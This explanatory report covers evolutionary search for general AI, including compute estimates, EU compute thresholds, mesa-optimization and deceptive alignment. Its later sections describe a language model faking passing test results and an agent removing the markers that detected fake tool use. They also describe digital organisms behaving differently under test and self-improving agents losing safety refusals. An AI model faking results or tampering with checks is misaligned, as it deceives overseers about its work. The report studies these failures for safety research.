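All the main systems need a score that a computer can calculate. This works for mathematics and software, but many scientific ideas have to be tested in a laboratory, and there is no agreed way to score an essay. An automatic score can also reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine faked a good result.

Writing the scoring function can take a lot of human work that measures of compute leave out. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The search therefore needs fewer trials partly because people have already narrowed the problem.

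The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the code that trains its language model, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this for future work because training takes so much computation. If each of its 80 new agents had to train a frontier model before being tested, the run would take about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. Testing changes on small models, as ShinkaEvolve did, avoids most of this computation, but it helps only if what works in a small model also works in a large one.

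## Could a developer with little computing power use these methods to overtake the leaders?

A start-up, a university group or a country cut off from advanced chips looks unlikely to overtake the leading AI developers with evolutionary or open-ended search. Such a developer can't expect to win by training the same kind of model with less hardware. Evolution needed no theory of intelligence, so a team that found the right search algorithm might reach general AI first. But repeating evolution's computation is far out of reach, and a method that needed little enough computing power for a small developer would probably help a large one even more.

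### The budget

Suppose a small developer owns eight H100 GPUs. At half their top speed, they perform about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP frontier training run. The evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, or 10^15 times the frontier run. Without better methods or hardware, the eight GPUs would need about 10^18 years to perform that much computation.

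Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast this happens for language models. It combines 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability score. Within three families of Llama models, each tenfold increase in training compute added an average of about 0.39 points. Across the leading models, better algorithms added about 0.30 points a year at constant compute. This equals the gain from 0.77 orders of magnitude more compute, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about six each year.

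At that rate, closing a gap of 15 orders of magnitude takes 15/0.78, or about 19 years. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Years from 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP | Years from 10^23 to 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Estimates cited in *GATE* | 38 | 45 |
| 4-fold | Ho and colleagues, using Llama 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 19 | 23 |
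| 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 | 12 | 14 |
| 50-fold | Top of their range | 9 | 11 |

The bottom of their range is a factor of one, which means no gain at all, and the gap would never close.

Even the central rate may not apply to evolutionary search. It measures how quickly developers reduce the computing power needed to reproduce an existing result, such as GPT-4's performance. Nobody has produced general AI by evolutionary search, so there is no known amount to reduce. Many of the improvements are also specific to language models, such as better ways to divide text into tokens. Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale, an assumption they did not have enough data to test.

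Evolutionary methods could also improve faster, because few people have worked on them. Three years after POET, ACCEL generated hard obstacle courses with less than 0.5% as many simulated steps, an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year. But this is one comparison on one kind of task, and ACCEL's walker could not do everything that POET's specialists could.

The leaders would benefit from better algorithms too, and their computing power is growing faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, that would close the leaders' gap of 15 orders of magnitude in about 10 years. A small developer with a constant budget gains only about 1.3-fold a year from cheaper chips and would take about 20 years. The leaders probably can't keep up their pace for a decade,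 because that would mean training runs of 10^33 FLOP. Still, waiting for general improvements in efficiency does not help a small developer catch up.

### How much better the method would have to be

A small developer doesn't need to repeat evolution if it finds a much more efficient method. Results from Ho and colleagues suggest roughly how much more efficient it would have to be. With the same algorithms as the leaders and a thousandth of their compute, a developer's model would score about 1.2 points lower. That gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and equals about two years of progress for the best models, which were gaining 0.55 points a year.

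To catch up, the small developer would need a method a thousand times as efficient as the leaders'. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that is almost four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The small developer would have to make that progress before anyone else did, then stay ahead while the leaders continued to improve.

This calculation assumes that both developers train from scratch. A small developer can avoid pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and using it to propose changes in an evolutionary search. But its rivals can do the same with their own, stronger models. The coding agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered solved more tasks when it ran on a newer language model, so a rival that copied such an agent and ran it on a stronger model could solve more tasks than the agent's inventor.

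### What a small team can do

Small teams have some advantages. Clune argues that they can start immediately on algorithms that might produce general AI, without the very large team that the manual path may eventually need. He also expected more major discoveries in generating environments than in the other two parts of his plan, because few researchers had studied it. Many university groups could also run a search on the scale of POET.

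Evolution strategies can also run on loosely connected computers, but these would not add enough computing power to repeat evolution's computation. A million home computers that each sustained 10^13 FLOP/s would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is comparable to a few frontier training runs, but more than 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

There is also evidence that useful ideas often take little compute to find. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute the inventors of each innovation used in their published experiments. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible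 on hardware no faster than eight H100 GPUs.

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, is on the list. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the small developer's eight GPUs could perform in about three hours.

These figures understate the work involved, because Barnett could not count most of the failed experiments, and many of the original papers did not test whether the idea still worked in large models. The computation required also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the typical innovation in this group will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, or eight years on the small developer's GPUs. But Barnett points out that researchers with little compute would probably run smaller experiments and look for different kinds of ideas.

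### Why finding the idea is not enough

The transformer also shows why a discovery made with little compute may not help its discoverer for long. Google researchers published it, and OpenAI and many others built their models on it. If a small team publishes a better evolutionary algorithm, the leading developers can run it with a thousand times as much compute. Keeping it secret would delay this, but the team might still need a partner with more compute to run it at full scale.

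Evolutionary search is particularly difficult for a small developer because testing candidates can account for most of the cost. Testing was most of the cost even for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tested its agents only on coding tasks.

A search for general intelligence might need much longer tests. If a human brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, as Cotra estimates, the small developer's GPUs could run four brain-sized candidates at human speed. In a year they would provide four years of experience in total, a fifth of what one candidate would need to reach the age of 20. A developer with 10^26 FLOP could test about 160 candidates to that age, which is still a tiny population for an evolutionary search.

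### Could progress come suddenly?

The best argument that a small developer could overtake the leaders is that past failures may be poor evidence of what a better algorithm could do. Clune thinks even an unintelligent process like evolution could produce the human mind under the right conditions. He also expects that fully learned systems that overtake hand-designed ones will then "rapidly far exceed" them.

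If the right conditions matter that much, progress could be sudden. A search that lacks one essential component, such as a way to keep inventing useful tasks, may stall however long it runs. Adding it could let the same hardware achieve far more. Outside observers would see only toy results for years, then rapid progress without any increase in compute.

In one small example, Enhanced POET kept making progress long after the original POET had stalled, because it had a better way of generating obstacle courses. The improvement was gradual, though, and walking was still the only skill its agents learned.

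OpenAI's o1 language model is a more impressive case. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how OpenAI trained an existing model to reason at length before answering. The extra training took relatively little compute, and the model could also use more compute for each answer. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI estimates that using the same additional compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. But the method relied on a strong pretrained model, so developers who already had one could use it first.

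Overall progress was much smoother. Ho and colleagues found that the score of the best models rose roughly in a straight line. The largest change they detected came in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. Even the arrival of reasoning models therefore coincided with a doubling of the pace, not a sudden jump equal to several years of progress. The ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other, or about four months of progress, so no developer had a long lead.

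That evidence ends in late 2025 and covers only language models, which all descend from similar methods, so a straight line through their scores can't rule out a jump by a very different kind of system. But the argument for a jump doesn't show that the new system would need little compute. Evolution had the right conditions and still needed an enormous amount of computation. The small developer needs an algorithm that works and takes less than about 10^23 FLOP to run.

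### What probability does the evidence support?

The record of failures is too short to show how unlikely success is. If ten teams seriously tried to reach general AI by open-ended search, each with a 10% chance of success, all ten would still fail 35% of the time. With a 1% chance each, all ten would fail 90% of the time. Ten failures would therefore be only weak evidence that the chance is 1% rather than 10%, and they would barely help distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

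Evolution used so much computation that a small developer has almost no chance of repeating it within the next decade. For a small developer to take the lead with a method that needs far less compute, the method must exist, the developer must find it first, and the developer must use it to build general AI before a richer rival copies it. If each of these had a 20% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance would be 0.8%. Nobody has measured these chances, so the evidence supports calling the outcome unlikely but not giving it a precise probability.

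Small developers have a far better chance on narrow problems whose solutions can be scored automatically, such as the circle packing problem on which ShinkaEvolve improved. Such a result can be valuable even if it brings the developer no closer to general AI.

### How legal thresholds count search

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight, so it matters whether a search's compute counts. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists others that depend on development costs or compute, including laws and bills in California,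 New York and Michigan.

According to an explanatory recital in the AI Act, the total includes everything intended to improve the model before its release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The European Commission's more detailed *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule of counting all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They are not legally binding and do not mention evolutionary search. The table applies their wording to the kinds of computation in a search.

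| Computation | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Trials whose scores change the model's parameters, as in evolution strategies | Appears to count, because it contributes directly to the updates |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including data that the developer discards |
| Tests that only measure what a model can do | Need not count |
| Exploratory experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them | Need not count |
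| Automated search over designs or training methods | Not addressed directly, but the general rule suggests that it counts if it improves the final model |

The guidelines exclude purely diagnostic evaluations from the compute count. In an evolutionary search, however, the scores determine which candidates survive, so the tests are part of how the model improves. Similarly, if a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

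Some searches begin with someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a model using about a ten-thousandth of its original training compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the program around a language model but not the model's parameters, and the Commission's guidelines give no example of such a change.

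A search on the scale of the evolution anchor would exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by 16 orders of magnitude. But the threshold would miss a highly capable model if a new method were efficient enough to produce it with less compute. The law still places any model with high-impact capabilities in the systemic-risk class, whatever its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommends using compute to identify models for closer examination and evaluations to help decide what safeguards they need.

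Steady efficiency gains also make any fixed threshold less informative. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take less than 5 × 10^22 FLOP in three years. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect such changes. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

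## Why might selection produce agents with goals that nobody chose?

An evolutionary search keeps the agents that score well, regardless of why they behave as they do. An agent can therefore pass every test while pursuing a goal its designers never intended, and then behave very differently outside the tests. Gradient descent has the same weakness. The problem looks worst for searches that evolve how agents learn or that invent their own tasks, because people specify even less of what those agents learn to pursue.

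### From scores to goals

The argument has three steps:

1. A fitness function scores an agent's behavior. It does not measure the goal, if any, behind that behavior.
2. Many different goals lead to the same behavior in the training environment, so they earn the same score.
3. Elsewhere, those goals can lead to different behavior, and the agent will pursue the goal it actually has.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things get the same score in every training maze. In a new maze with a blue door and a red ball, only the agent that looks for doors succeeds.

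More varied training helps only if the tests reveal the difference between the two agents. Suppose one training maze in 100 has a red ball closer than the door. A test of 100 random mazes then has a 37% chance of including no such maze, in which case they tie.

In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns its reward when the lamp is on. An agent that values button presses and an agent that values light will behave identically, both pressing the button as often as they can. No score based on their behavior can distinguish them, even though anyone studying the timing could tell that the reward comes from the lamp.

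Humans are the usual real-world example. Natural selection favored genes that left more copies of themselves, but few people care how common their genes are. They care about food, sex, company and their children, and caring about these things generally helped our ancestors reproduce. Many people use contraception to have sex without reproducing.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that selection will often favor substitute goals, such as avoiding pain, because they take less thought to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of having children twenty years later. Avoiding pain requires much less reasoning. Early humans also had no way to discover DNA, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn model of genetics.

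### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is for from what it is trying to do. A bottle cap is for keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't trying to do anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. When a training process produces an optimizer, they call that optimizer a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below".

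The base objective is the standard that the training process uses to choose between systems, such as a fitness function. The mesa-objective is the standard that the resulting system uses to choose between actions. If the system is good at pursuing its own objective, the relationship is:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

- θ is whatever the training process adjusts, such as a network's parameters.
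- π_θ is the system's policy, the rule it follows in choosing actions.
- O_base and O_mesa are the base objective and the mesa-objective.
- E is the average over the training environment, and argmax picks the option with the highest value.

A mesa-objective affects the outcome only through the policy it produces, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy in training score equally well on the base objective, however different they are.

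Getting an AI to do what people want involves two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a base objective that captures what the designers want. Inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. A cleaning robot could fail at inner alignment by valuing dust in its vacuum cleaner instead of clean floors. It would clean well in training but might later vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. In the most worrying case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a system understands the base objective and behaves well only because doing so serves a different goal of its own.

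Evolved systems don't always have a mesa-objective. Plants respond to light and water without planning, and nothing suggests that a POET walker, with its 2,720 weights, does more than turn sensor readings into leg movements. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when planning becomes worthwhile. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of possible policies. The training process has P bits to spend on an environment with N situations, each of which needs a different policy. Producing an agent that can do x bits of its own searching costs f(x) bits. Each situation then receives a total of:

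(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P, the total number of bits available, is 10,000, and each bit of searching ability takes 100 bits to produce. Using all of them on searching ability gives an agent 100 bits in every situation. If the agent does no searching, the 10,000 bits of tuning are divided among the situations, which gives 1,000 bits for each of ten situations but only 10 for each of 1,000. The advantage of producing an agent that plans for itself therefore grows as the environment becomes more varied.

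Open-ended search aims to create this kind of variety, so the model implies that such a search should favor agents that plan. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions. For example, it leaves out the time planning takes, and a search that penalizes slow agents may instead produce agents that react quickly without planning. They add that the same penalty could make any planners that emerge more likely to have crude substitute goals.

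### What open-ended search adds

In the maze, a person wrote down the intended goal, so a tester could compare the agent's behavior with it. Open-ended search has no final goal to compare against. An instruction to keep producing new and learnable challenges doesn't specify how an agent should treat people. A machine may also write the tasks. People wrote the scoring rule for POET's walkers, but in OMNI-EPIC, language models wrote both the tasks and the code that judged success.

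Clune concedes much of this in the safety section of his paper on AI-generating algorithms. He writes that the values of an AI produced this way are "less likely to be aligned with our own" because its developers have less control than if they had built it piece by piece. Some ways of making the search more likely to succeed could also make the AI's values more dangerous. If researchers copied the ruthless competition of life on Earth, they might get an AI capable of violence, hatred and deception because those traits helped it survive. They could do this without noticing what their incentives encouraged. If competition turned out to be faster, or people merely thought it was, some developers might take the risk.

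He also expects such an AI to be a very large black box, but notes that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that this may make little difference. He still favors the research, together with safety work, partly because he doubts that society would leave the fastest route to general AI unexplored.

Competition can reward either deception or honesty, depending on the environment. In a hypothetical simulated world, two agents earn 3 points each from an honest trade. If one cheats, it earns 5 and its partner earns nothing, and if both cheat, they earn 1 each. An agent that cheats ten honest strangers in turn earns 50 points, while an honest agent would earn 30. But if it trades ten times with one partner, who starts cheating back after the first betrayal, it earns only 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. The designers may therefore decide which trait wins by choosing how often agents meet again,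 perhaps without realizing it.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) extends the warning to all AI, including systems trained by gradient descent. He argues that natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and that companies will copy the AI agents that succeed and drop the others. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to perform better. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

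In this argument, "selfish" describes a trait's effects and does not require a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand, because this reduces human control. Market selection could therefore spread harmful traits even among AIs that have no goals of their own.

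The essay *The Selfish Machine* raises the objection that humans and gorillas are products of natural selection, so an AI that isn't would have no reason to want to dominate anyone. People also choose which AIs to copy, which makes the process more like animal breeding, and breeders have made dogs much friendlier than wolves. This comparison is reassuring only if customers can see the traits they want to avoid. A company that sees only its profits may end up selecting an agent that cheats without getting caught. The objection about natural selection also has less force against a search that deliberately recreates it.

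### Does the human example apply to gradient descent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses human evolution as a warning about current AI training. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases their core claim as being that knowing how a mind was shaped reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. It would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or the artificial sweetener sucralose. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains the parallel with AI. Developers can't directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they train it with outward measures such as human approval. The AI might end up with an odd preference. Once it had more power, it could best satisfy that preference with something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

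*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) answers an earlier version of the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many areas while the methods for keeping it aligned stop working. Pope's answer depends on the difference between evolution, the outer loop, and learning within a lifetime, the inner loop. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, all within a single generation. Evolution does not correct a person who learns something that does not help them reproduce, whereas gradient descent adjusts the trained network itself.

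To repeat what happened to humans, Pope argues, a developer would have to do three things:

- create an inner learner whose own training objective makes no mention of human values;
- give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process;
- let it run without supervision.

He adds that modern people's brains have the same design as ancient people's but learned from different experiences. Contraception therefore does not show how an already trained system behaves when its surroundings change. This is a good objection to using contraception as evidence about a finished neural network, but it doesn't affect the red-door argument, which doesn't depend on humans.

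Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also think that gradient descent resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution. A person raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree. On this view, training data is a good guide to the values an AI will learn.

Other critics doubt that humans departed from what evolution selected. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* argues that natural selection favors particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favors them. Selection among peppered moths favored dark wings when pollution blackened English cities, then light wings again as the air cleared. Humans inherited separate desires to have sex, have children and care for them, along with a tendency to weigh these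 desires against other needs. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. People who have few children today may be acting on the same evolved preferences in different circumstances. The essay concludes that an AI selected by a constant standard should be even more likely to keep doing what it was selected for.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure, since it didn't lead us to stop reproducing and die out. That is a reason to doubt that a mismatch between goals must end in disaster. But a developer needs an AI to pursue the intended result, and an AI that reliably pursues traits that merely accompanied that result in training doesn't meet that need. Open-ended search also lacks the constant standard that is supposed to make AI safer than evolution, because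 its tasks keep changing, as the moths' surroundings did.

### Searches that evolve the learner

Pope's reply is strongest for the usual way of training AI, in which gradient descent adjusts the final network, and weaker for a search that evolves learners. Barnett and colleagues accept that if a developer trains an algorithm that in turn trains a network, the outer objective may be a poor guide to the network's behavior. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution had to specify the whole brain through the narrow "information funnel" of DNA. Ordinary deep learning has no such funnel because it sets each parameter directly, but they suggest that one could return when an outer process designs the learner.

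The search methods in earlier sections differ greatly in how closely they match Pope's conditions.

| System | What the outer process changes | What shapes the agent afterwards | Match with Pope's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET walkers | The network's weights | Nothing | None, because there is no inner learner |
| Evolved image classifiers | The network's architecture | Gradient descent toward labels that people chose | Weak, because people chose the inner objective |
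| Darwin Gödel Machine | The program around a language model | Instructions and feedback during each task | Weak, because the language model itself doesn't change |
| AdA | The network's weights, by gradient descent | A few attempts that it remembers | Partial, but the inner learning is brief |
| An AI-generating algorithm that evolves learning rules and rewards | The rules by which agents learn | Long experience in machine-made environments | Potentially all three |

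Suppose the outer loop of an AI-generating algorithm gives each candidate 20 years of simulated experience before scoring it. At Pope's rate of two updates a second, the candidate learns from 1.2 billion updates in that time. Anything it comes to value during those years can survive selection if it doesn't lower the score.

Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, because it would be a very inefficient way to improve an AI. In his example, a two-level method used 10 to 40 times as much compute in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner-loop compute. The enormous amount of compute needed to repeat evolution also supports his view. This inefficiency is a reason to expect that nobody will build such a system, but it wouldn't make the system's goals easier to predict if somebody did. Developers could also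 avoid Pope's third condition by checking on the learners during their simulated lives, though this would mean automating less of the process.

### Is selection worse than gradient descent?

When selection acts directly on a network's weights, there is no clear reason to expect it to produce worse goals than gradient descent would. Both methods adjust a system according to its outputs, so neither can distinguish between two goals that always lead to the same behavior. Hubinger and colleagues apply their argument to both gradient descent and genetic algorithms, which they treat as forms of local search.

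Gradient descent gives developers finer control over a network than selection does, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this could make the problem worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors also had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Genes that made people care about honesty were a simple solution. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in a network, so an AI can learn to sound honest in each situation without caring about honesty.

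This argument doesn't show that artificial evolution is safe, because human values also depended on how our ancestors lived. Yudkowsky and Soares say that rerunning evolution from roughly the jellyfish stage would almost certainly not produce human values, which most evolved animals lack.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version of gradient descent that uses small random batches of data, with those found by random guessing. For each of several tasks, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often the networks arrived at each solution. They also estimated how often random parameters that fit the training data would give the same solution. The two frequencies matched closely, which suggests that the architecture largely determines which solution is found.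 If so, selection and gradient descent might often find the same solutions, including the same unintended ones.

Later results were mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that random guessing generalizes worse as networks get wider but better as they get deeper. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) noted that gradient descent had beaten guessing in experiments with at most 32 training examples, while studies with much more data had found random solutions to be about as good or better. It tested networks of roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights on 30, 300 and 600 training images, and gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the data grew.

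These experiments are only indirect evidence about goals. The image tests used new examples of the same kind as the training data, but unintended goals matter most when conditions change. Evolution may also reach different solutions than random guessing does, because it modifies earlier survivors instead of starting afresh each time.

Evolution does better in a comparison of how networks are organized inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a small network from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Each network takes a position in the picture and returns a color. This one drew a skull, and they used gradient descent to train another network to draw exactly the same picture. The evolved network was much better organized. In the trained network, pieces of a single concept were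 scattered across disconnected parts, and features that should have been independent interfered with each other. Networks that behave identically can therefore work very differently inside, as the argument from scores to goals assumes.

Picbreeder's networks may be better organized more because they had no fixed target than because they were selected. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that Picbreeder favors networks in which small changes produce varied pictures that people find compelling, while gradient descent only had to match an image. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution toward a single fixed objective to produce disorganized networks too. When *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures instead of people, a skull network was far less disorganized than the one trained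 by gradient descent, but its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as an opening mouth. A better-organized agent might be easier to inspect for unwanted goals, but these networks only draw pictures and have no goals.

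## What have evolved systems done when the score and the intention differed?

Evolved systems have often earned high scores in ways their designers did not want. Most of the known cases show only that the score was badly designed, because the systems were too simple to have goals. The best evidence of a more lasting aim comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning, which, like evolution, favors behavior according to its results. Developers have several safeguards, but a safety test can become unreliable once it is part of the score.

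### Cases from the early decades

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories, chosen from 90 submissions, from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms had surprised them. It includes only the most striking ones, so it doesn't show how often such surprises happen. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it clearly describes the basic problem of a score that differs from what was intended.

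In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk, but they became tall and rigid and fell over. When a 10-meter tower topples, its center moves about 5 meters sideways, which averages half a meter per second over the ten seconds. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

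When Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, he had to correct the score more than once. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The results improved almost tenfold, but he saw that the creatures were tall poles with heavy heads that tipped over and swung their feet into the air.

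GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. In one experiment, it scored each candidate program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

In the most worrying case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

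Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, but copying speeds kept rising. Certain tasks sped up copying, and organisms had evolved to perform them only some of the time. In a simple model, an organism that performs such a task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p and afterwards benefits a fraction p of the time. The product p(1 − p) is highest when p is one half, so the test favored organisms that performed the task about half the time. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each family line in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

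### Exploiting a score without having a goal

One way to tell an exploit from a goal is to change the situation so that the exploit no longer works. An agent that wanted a high score would look for another way to get one, whereas Sims's creatures would fall over again. New tricks did appear after researchers corrected their scores, but further rounds of selection produced them, rather than any one creature's persistence.

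Ofria's organisms behaved differently in the test than outside it, which resembles the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues describe. But these organisms were short programs that reacted to their inputs, and nothing suggests that they represented a goal or understood that they were in a test. A safety test can therefore fail badly even when the system that passes it does not intend to deceive anyone.

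### Tampering with a check

In a more recent case, the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved the code around a language model. When the model's input became very long, it sometimes claimed to have run tests it had never run and made up results in which they all passed. Selection did not cause this, because the search never changed the model.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate search to get rid of the faking. They gave each agent three programming tasks and scored each task as follows:

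- 0 points if the model faked the use of a tool.
- 1 point if it did not.
- 2 points if it also used real tools every time the agent called it.

To detect fake tool uses, the program around the model added special markers to its record of each real one. The model tended to copy these markers when it made up a tool use, so a marker in the model's own text indicated a fake.

After 150 iterations, the best agent that had not exploited the check averaged 1.67 points, equivalent to two perfect tasks and one half-solved task. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes to the original by removing the markers, which it had been instructed to leave alone. The model could still fake its tool use, but the check could no longer detect this. The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that tampering was more frequent when they could.

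The perfect score doesn't prove that the agent was trying to cheat. A comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured record, so the model may have meant to tidy up the program. The search would have favored the change either way, because it used only the score.

### Losing safety behavior that the score ignores

A search can also weaken good behavior without anything like cheating. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies language-model agents that improve themselves by changing their parameters, memories, tools or working procedures. The paper uses "evolution" broadly, and several of the agents do not keep a population of competing copies.

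In one experiment, a coding agent recorded strategies it had learned from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. In another, an automated search spent 20 iterations improving a procedure for solving programming problems. Neither process rewarded harmful behavior, but both agents became much more likely to write harmful code. The table also shows the results of adding a simple instruction, either to treat memories only as references or to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

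| Measurement on requests for harmful code | Before | After self-improvement | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Procedure: agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Procedure: harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

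The refusal rate in the second experiment may have fallen without any change in the model's willingness to help. The improved procedure makes three attempts and combines them. If each attempt ended in refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so only 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. This is only a rough check, because real attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent. But Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could favor a detailed harmful answer over a simpler, harmless one.

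Another agent acquired something closer to a lasting aim. It handled simulated customer service requests and remembered how customers had rated it. Its behavior was stable for the first 50 rounds, but then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Its memory carried this habit into later conversations. When the researchers gave seven models hand-written memories, the models often made similar mistakes, but none did so without the memories. Deleting the memories might therefore remove the habit, which would be much harder if it were in the model's parameters.

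Changing the parameters also caused problems. Every model that trained on programming puzzles it had written itself became less safe, even when the puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

The results on tools are harder to interpret because there is no comparison from before the agents began creating tools. On average, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of tests in which they could create a tool and reuse it later. This shows that they often write insecure software, but not that self-improvement made them less safe.

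### How an untargeted trait spreads

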